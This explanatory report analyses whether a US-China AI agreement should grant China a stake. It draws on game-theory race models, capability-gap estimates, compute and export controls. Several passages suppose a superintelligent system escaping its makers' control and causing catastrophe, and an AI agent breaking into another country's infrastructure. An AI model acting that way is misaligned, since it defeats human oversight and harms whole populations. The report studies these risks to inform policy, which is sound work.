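# Whether an international AI agreement should give China a stake in governance while it trails in the AI race

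## The question and the terms it turns on

The United States and China run the two largest efforts to build advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit this work, partly because they fear that competition will lead states to neglect safety. Some of the drafts would guarantee China a stake in return for accepting the limits. A stake here means a vote in the body that runs the agreement, the use of shared technology, part of the income, or a right to inspect.

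The United States is ahead of China in AI, though the size of its lead depends on how it is measured. People who agree on this draw opposite conclusions from it about whether an international agreement should give China a stake in governance.

Supporters of giving China a stake argue that a state expecting to finish second gives up little by ending the race and has much to fear if it continues. An essay in Lawfare says second place could, at worst, mean annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI had made it militarily unassailable. It adds that a state that falls behind mid-race has a strong incentive to attack before the gap becomes permanent. China therefore has reasons to accept limits now that it would not have if it were level with the United States, and a stake would give it a benefit to weigh against the hope of catching up.

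Opponents want to protect the American lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* explains that the Trump administration also believes American models running on American hardware around the world preserve its leverage over the technology. Giving China chips, models or vetoes would reduce that leverage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That warning applies to a mutual agreement only if one expects China to cheat or to gain more from the terms.

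A lead can also make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks President Trump has more leeway to approve discussions with Beijing because he is confident that the US is ahead. Chan still considers a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### The technology

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Training produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes further compute with each use. A state that has an excellent model but few chips can therefore do little with it.

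Treaty drafters are interested in compute because it is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to detect and count than ideas or data. Most proposals set a threshold in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations used to train a model, and regulate whatever exceeds it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act uses the top figure to mark general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, any threshold soon becomes outdated, and someone needs the authority to change it.

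A frontier model is at or near the highest level of ability any developer has reached. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it. An agreement could forbid further open-weight releases, but it could not recall copies already in circulation. Access to a model also gives little incentive to a state that can download it.

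Superintelligence does not yet exist, and it has no agreed definition. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the word for a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The prospect of such a system raises the stakes of the race because its makers might lose control of it, which would harm every country, or might keep control and use it to dominate other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the second outcome as a passage from "anarchy to hierarchy", from a world with no authority above states to one in which a single state dominates the others. The winner's advantage is how much better off the first state to build superintelligence would be than the second. Its size is disputed, and much of the argument about China depends on it.

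Since September 2026, the White House has complicated the vocabulary by using "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence of every kind. It said that both presidents had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council's account of the presidents' meeting, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces beside the American one, uses "AI" instead. An official "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI, and its name implies nothing about limits on superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

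### Four kinds of agreement

An incident channel requires the least of the two states. Each agrees to contact the other when something goes badly wrong, for instance when an AI agent breaks into the other country's infrastructure and its government has to show that it did not order an attack. China's position in the race hardly matters here, since both sides can use the channel without giving up any chips. This is also as far as diplomacy has come. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up such a channel and a regular dialogue, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. According to Bessent, the presidents also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found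 no mention of this agreement in the written statements from the talks.

Common safety rules would apply inside AI laboratories. Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a treaty under which any developer above a compute threshold must pass audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of public safety institutes could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. Much would depend on the auditors' judgement, because tests may not settle whether a system is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that they could not yet certify this. Giving China a stake in this kind of agreement could therefore give Chinese officials a say over whether an American company may go ahead with development.

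A cap forbids training above a set limit, and a moratorium halts development above a limit until some condition allows it to resume. The effect on a lead depends on where the limit is set. If both states are already above it, both stop and the leader keeps what it has built, unless the agreement also restricts existing models. If only the leader has reached it, the trailing state may continue up to the limit and close the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft moratorium, treats the United States and China as the core parties, whose agreement would be enough to bring in or contain other developers. It suggests that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could attract more countries. Each party would want assurance that no other was running a secret project.

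Under joint development, the two states would build the most advanced systems together. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes a hypothetical laboratory that would train a single base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, with the two governments splitting the compute for running them about equally. China's stake would be the main substance of such a deal, and the leading state would contribute the most, so the American objection to sharing applies fully here, though it barely applies to an incident channel. A person can therefore consistently favour giving China a stake in common safety rules and oppose giving it one in a joint laboratory.

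### Four kinds of stake

What China might receive also varies, and one agreement could combine several of these:

- Decision rights: China votes when the members meet to raise or lower the compute threshold.
- Technology access: China gets its own version of a jointly built model and the compute to run it.
- Income: China receives a fixed percentage of what American companies earn from their most advanced models.
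- Inspection rights: Chinese engineers may enter an American data centre to check that nobody is training a forbidden model there.

They differ in what the United States would give up. It can stop payments if China breaks the agreement, but China would keep its copy of any model it had received. Inspection is normally mutual, so if the United States admitted Chinese engineers, it would expect to send its own to Chinese sites. China already accepts foreign inspectors in another field. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside Chinese nuclear regulators.

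Decision rights can mean a veto shared by two powers or one vote among nearly two hundred. Beijing's public position is closer to the second. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI race*, writes that China wants the United Nations to ensure that developed and developing countries have an equal say in the rules. A private agreement between Washington and Beijing would be hard to reconcile with that position, even if it offered China generous terms.

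### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It offers a compact way to set out the disagreement about whether either government would keep to a moratorium that both had signed. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

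Critics of a moratorium usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the table below, each state either restrains its AI development or races. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

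If China holds back, the United States gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing scores higher in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is unstable because either state can gain a point by breaking it, and signing an agreement does not by itself change any of these scores.

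Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. If the winner may well lose control of what it has built, then winning alone is worse than nobody racing. Swapping the two highest payoffs expresses this:

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

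Now a state that expects the other to hold back does best to hold back too, since it gets 4 by doing so and 3 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. A mutual race is also stable, because a state that expects the other to race gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

The danger is guessing wrong about what the other side will do. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If restraining while China races would be a catastrophe, as Lawfare describes second place, the payoff for that outcome might be −4 instead of 0. The required confidence then rises to six sevenths, about 86 per cent. Two governments that both sincerely want a halt can still fail to get one if either is less confident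 than that in the other.

Which payoff table fits depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with losing the race. Roussel and colleagues modelled this comparison in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. In their model, states choose between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states rate the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as low, the only stable outcome is a race. The preprint calls this case "Preemption", and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. When they rate the harm as higher, the model can enter the "Trust" case, which has two stable outcomes. When they rate it as high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. Because the results depend on how each government perceives the harm, the two could be playing different games, and one sceptical government is enough to prevent a joint pause. If Washington's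 payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and Beijing's are those of the trust dilemma, Washington races and Beijing's best response is to race too.

In both tables the states are equals, but the dispute arose because China is behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the incentive to race is strongest when the two states are closely matched.

The tables help show what a stake could change. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint yields six points in total, but each state would need at least four to have no reason to cheat. Dividing the six points differently therefore cannot sustain an agreement by itself. The agreement would also need a penalty for racing or a benefit that exists only under it. In the trust dilemma, only a small transfer is possible. The United States prefers mutual restraint to racing alone by one point, so a stake that took more than one point from it would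 put it back in the prisoner's dilemma. Inspection rights instead affect *p*, by giving each side evidence about what the other is doing.

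## How far China trails, and by which measure

If closely matched states have the most reason to race, it matters whether China is months or years behind. Its best released models trail by several months, but it is further behind, perhaps by years, in the chips it owns and can make. China is ahead in energy infrastructure and may be ahead in using AI in factories and services.

### Models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with estimates that America led by six to twelve months, which had reassured American policymakers.

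A week later, British and American government testers published much less flattering results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The testers called these results preliminary, but they differ greatly from the Arena result. A country can catch up in one skill while still trailing in another, so a fair estimate of the gap needs many tests and a way to convert scores into time.

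Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures China's lag on each day since 2023 by counting back to the last day when the best American score was no higher than the best Chinese score on the day being measured, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. In December 2025, when the data end, the best Chinese score was about 145. OpenAI's o3 model had passed that level in April, so the lag was about eight months.

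The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also put the gap at eight months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April using a method from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek V4. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

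DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report featured benchmarks on which V4 was roughly level with American models, whereas CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included some tests that are not public. A selection of CAISI's scores shows how much depends on this:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
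|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

When both models score near the maximum, the gap between them almost disappears because the test has too few questions hard enough to separate them. This is one reason to distrust gaps in percentages. In October, the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that top Chinese models were 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which also noted that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. In late November, Tom's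 Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a shortfall of 28 per cent. The two figures don't show that the gap grew ninefold in seven weeks, though newer American models and a change in Artificial Analysis's method explain part of the difference.

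Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on Arena in March 2026. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted result.

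Government testers have looked most closely at hacking skills. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how many months before two Chinese open-weight models closed models of equal ability had been released. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag had narrowed. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 stalled at step 17 on the same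 simulated network in July, which suggests that it had not repeated them.

The latest estimates of China's lag differ. In May Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is a fair proxy for China's lag, since nearly all its leading models are open-weight. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap might grow to nine. That last figure deserves less confidence than a measurement because it comes from a trade publication's summary of several reports.

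All these estimates cover released models, and a laboratory in either country may be holding back something stronger. A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the end of 2025, China was eight months behind, and the top American model led by about nine points on Epoch AI's index. In early 2026, a four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to eight points. The two comparisons cover different groups of models, but they suggest that the lag halved because the frontier was moving faster, while the difference in ability hardly changed.

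### Compute and chip manufacture

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander puts America's lead in total computing power at ten to one, which he equates to a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. He gives no calculation for the ratio, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. He also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the compute each country would add during 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. These forecasts differ almost entirely because of American policy and its enforcement.

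Spending plans for 2026 show a similar ratio. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. On average, the four American companies would each spend about nine times as much that year as Alibaba would per year. Fudan University reports that Stanford's index puts American private investment in AI at roughly 23 times China's. Private investment leaves out state money, however, and China has a new $138 billion national venture fund with robotics among its key targets.

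Counts of chips by country also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies have for years rented in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A chip in one of those data centres does not count towards China's total, even while a Chinese laboratory is training a model on it.

If the compute shortage sets China back one to two years but its models trail by only four to eight months, Chinese developers are making up the difference somehow. Chan thinks they probably do so through more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas compute and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alexander argues that Chinese models get no more out of their compute than American ones, and that an advance in one country soon spreads to the other or is stolen. The disagreement affects whether China could ever overtake, because a laboratory that relies on copying can follow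 closely but needs a stronger model to copy. Chan answers that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish.

China's lag is probably longest in making chips. Domestic suppliers took 41 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, according to the market researcher IDC. Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. The 41 per cent share measures how far China has replaced imports that the United States restricts, but not whether the replacements are as good. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain significantly behind Nvidia's latest. Huawei compensates by wiring large numbers of its chips together. It planned to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 of its own.

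China's bottleneck is its chip factories. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes but is barred from selling to China. Chinese factories instead expose each layer several times with an older type of machine, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. They aim to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years off. Alexander reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, though he bases his account of Chinese strategy mostly on private conversations.

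### Electricity, talent and use

Fudan University reports that Stanford's index places China ahead in energy infrastructure. This lead matters because the largest American data centres are reaching a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Spare electricity also offsets some of China's weakness in chips, since Huawei's clusters need more power than comparable American systems to do the same work. It does not make up for a shortfall in the number of chips China can produce.

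China also leads the index in talent development, patents and publications. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That figure is four years old and comes from a Carnegie Endowment study of whether top Chinese researchers had stayed in the United States, so it probably includes people who trained in China but work for American companies.

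Evidence about use in the economy is more indirect. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford index figures that rank the United States only 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28.3 per cent, with Singapore at 61 per cent. The country with the best models is therefore not the heaviest user of AI, but these figures don't show where China ranks. Chan reports that developers have downloaded more Chinese than American models from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But he regards Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving cars, and American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a price war could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030, according to The Business Times.

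### What export controls do to the gap

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In 2026 it loosened some of the controls and extended others.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its rules to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, provided that the US government received part of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. In May the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. Together they could have bought about 750,000, as many as Huawei planned to make of its newest Ascend model that year. Fudan University noted that Nvidia had not delivered any by 25 May. President Trump said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop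 its own chips. Fudan puts more weight on the American terms, saying that Beijing suspected the United States could use the testing to tamper with the chips, and that paying Washington a share of the revenue would have meant recognising its authority over the supply chain.

The extension concerned rented chips. A company that may not import a chip can still use it over the internet if the chip is in a country such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, while data centres in the region had idle capacity. Those reports came within two weeks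 of the new rules, too soon to tell how long the effect will last.

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the one input in which the American lead is large and growing, and that selling chips gives up that lead. Alexander points out that every chip sold to China is also one that an American company cannot use. He thinks the safety regulations then under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to training costs, and that the choice between strict enforcement and open sales matters far more to the race than any of them.

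Critics reply that controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from mid-2025, puts the cost to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. It also cites China's retaliatory bans on critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. Chan thinks controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term, partly because they have pushed Chinese laboratories to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

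It is hard to establish what would have happened without controls. In 2014, long before the restrictions, China announced that it meant to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030, which supports Alexander's view that it would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Chan answers that the restrictions turned this ambition into a priority covering almost every part of the supply chain. China's caution about the H200 fits either account, since Beijing may always have preferred its own chips, or may have learned from four years of controls not to depend on American ones.

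People who expect superintelligence within a few years will value a delay now and care little about Chinese factories in the 2030s, while those who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades will worry more about having spurred a permanent rival.

### Whether China is racing

The two countries may not be racing toward the same goal. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises output in many industries, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work. He cited the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which concern manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services.

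Alexander describes a compatible strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Under it, China accepts a lag of one or two years in models, keeps that lag from growing by smuggling chips and copying advances, and tries to win by building somewhat weaker AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. He infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise a lag of that length would alarm them.

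The inference is weaker than it looks, because a government that believed in superintelligence but lacked chips would also build factories, copy what it could and make the most of the models it had. Chan himself attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and use partly to its shortage of compute and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities. China's present behaviour therefore reveals little about what it would do with ten times the chips. The semiconductor drive, which Chan likens to the Manhattan Project, would help China pursue either superintelligence or wider use of AI.

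Some Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the state. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and Alexander describes Chinese disbelief in superintelligence but makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive. Companies like these could take China to the frontier without a government decision to pursue it. Beijing's policy could also change. According to the Cairo Review essay, Chinese officials know the American argument that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, but have probably not thought through its implications. On the essay's account, if they came to believe it, they might take action against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from, that they would not otherwise consider.

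The evidence so far favours Chan's view of official policy, but it is unclear how long that policy will last. A cap on the largest training runs would be less of a setback for a government that wants AI in its factories than for one that wants superintelligence.

### Which way the gap is moving

How a government views a seven-month lag depends on whether it expects to catch up by 2028 or to be two years behind by then. If it expects to catch up, it has a reason to put off any limit that would freeze its position.

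China has grounds to expect either that it will catch up or that it will fall further behind. The gap on UK AISI's cyber tests has narrowed and wafer output is planned to grow, but restrictions on rented chips, tighter defences against distillation and the size of American investment could set China back. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States was ahead but that China remained close enough to believe it could catch up. He said this complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported.

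Proposals for an agreement tend to treat the gap as fixed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the United States will stay about seven months ahead, but cautions that the incentives of states entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of that lead. Those incentives would also depend on how each government expects the lead to change. An American official who believes that the November rule will extend it to a year or more has little reason to offer China much today. If Beijing meanwhile expects its new factories to narrow the gap, both governments will prefer to negotiate later, when each expects to be stronger.

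## What a trailing state gains by joining

A state in China's position could gain four things by joining an agreement: escape from a race it will probably lose, protection from an accident caused by the leader, influence over the rules while it still has leverage, and time to catch up. Researchers derive these motives from models of self-interested states, so Beijing's stated or actual views may differ.

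The United States would object to some of China's four gains more than others. An accident with an American system could harm both countries, so preventing one benefits both, though the precautions take time. Chinese votes on the rules would restrict American companies, and giving China time to catch up would shrink the American lead, so the United States would count both as losses. How much it loses by letting China escape the race depends on the terms. It loses much less if it still expects to finish first than if the agreement removes the reward for winning.

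### How a rival close behind makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster.

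When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but the second team limits how careful the winner can be. The winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it roughly a 0.2 chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 0.4 chance of a success worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. If the enmity were 1 instead, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

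The trailing team is therefore exposed to a large risk from the leader's system, and the leader takes that risk only because a rival is close behind. Both are safer if the enmity between them falls. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and giving China a stake in an agreement could also reduce it.

In this model a disaster can never be worse than total defeat, because both are worth 0 when enmity is at its maximum. Someone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would reject that assumption. Removing it is one of the main changes in Roussel and colleagues' May 2026 preprint.

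### A model of two unequal states

Roussel and colleagues let two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Five quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − *W*.
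- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is what both states lose in a catastrophe. If *C* is 1, the catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the stronger state wins. When it is close to 0, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In its formulas, however, one of the two states always succeeds, so σ works more like luck. The 15 per cent risk from racing draws on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That result supports a risk of roughly this size, but not 15 per cent specifically.

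If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses gains speed worth 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in extra capability. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the leading state wins 73.1 per cent of the time if both pause, and the trailing state wins 26.9 per cent. If only the trailing state races, the effective gap shrinks to 0.05 and its chance of winning rises to 43.8 per cent. If only the leading state races, the gap widens to 0.35 and the leader wins 85.2 per cent of the time. The gap can't be converted into months, so these probabilities are the best guide to what 0.2 means.

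Each state then compares its expected payoffs. For state *i* facing state *j*, the payoff is

P(*i* wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(*i* loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

The first bracket is the value of winning, reduced by the chance that the winner's own system escapes control. The second is the value of losing, which depends on how careful the other state was. A mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence, but with no risk of catastrophe. Such a pause resembles slow, careful development under common rules more than an indefinite ban.

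If the leading state is pausing, the trailing state does better to pause too when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1.

The leading state's condition is the same, except that its chance of losing, 1 − P, replaces P. With a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1, the trailing state pauses only if *C* is at least about 1.57. The leading state's threshold is −0.05, and since *C* cannot be negative, the leading state will always pause if the trailing state does.

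A second pair of thresholds determines whether a state pauses even though its rival is racing. In the example these are 0.70 for the leading state and 3.63 for the trailing one. The four thresholds together divide the possibilities into what the preprint calls four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome | When it occurs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 0.70 |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the trailing state races | C from 0.70 to 1.57 |
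| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 1.57 |
| Trust | Either both pause or both race | Never at this gap |

The Trust world is the trust dilemma described in *The Manhattan Trap*. With the other settings unchanged, it occurs only if the gap is below about 0.12. At larger gaps, the leader can pause alone without losing too much, but the trailing state does not want to follow.

### Why the trailing state is harder to persuade

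That is an awkward result for anyone who assumes that a state in second place will be glad to stop. The trailing state gives up its best chance of winning, and if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth nothing to it. Applying the same formulas to other gaps shows how the problem grows:

| Gap | Trailing state's chance if both pause | Its chance if it alone races | C needed for the trailing state to pause | C needed for the leading state to pause |
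|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67.9% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 26.9% | 43.8% | 1.57 | Any |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 22.3% | 2.10 | Any |

A mutual race is most likely when the states are nearly level. As the gap widens, the leading state loses interest in racing, while the trailing state becomes harder to stop.

If luck matters less (σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2), the stronger state wins more reliably, and the trailing state's chance of winning under a mutual pause falls from 26.9 to 11.9 per cent. It then pauses only if *C* is at least 3.56, because a trailing state that believes the outcome is largely settled has less to lose by refusing to pause.

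Whether 1.57 is a high threshold depends on how much harm a government expects from uncontrolled superintelligence. A government that expects human extinction might put *C* at 10 or 100, and would then pause in every row of the table. One that expects an expensive industrial accident at worst might put *C* near 0. The threshold also depends on the estimated risk of racing. It would be 2.23 if racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, and 0.89 with a 30 per cent risk.

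The model assumes both states know *C*. In reality, neither can observe what the other believes, and a government has a motive to misstate its own view. A trailing state that wants a payment for pausing may pretend to be less afraid than it is.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been growing among experts, the public and governments. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a British summit in November 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. China signed the declaration, but its signature is little evidence of whether its leaders would put *C* at 0.5 or 5. Official concern can also recede, as it did when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

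### What a payment would change

A stake could give the trailing state something of value if it loses the race but the winner's AI is safe. The preprint does not model payments, so the calculation below extends it. The calculation keeps the gap and uncertainty at 0.2, the winner's advantage at 1 and the safety of racing at 0.85. It sets *C* at 1, which is too low for the trailing state to pause voluntarily. Each cell lists the leading state's expected payoff, then the trailing state's, as fractions of the prize for a safe win.

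| C = 1, no payment | Trailing state pauses | Trailing state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state pauses | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.497, 0.306 |
| Leading state races | 0.596, 0.020 | 0.471, 0.079 |

In the Subversion world, if there is no payment, the leading state does better by pausing whether its rival races or pauses, while the trailing state does better by racing. The leader then gets 0.497, instead of the 0.731 it would get if both states paused.

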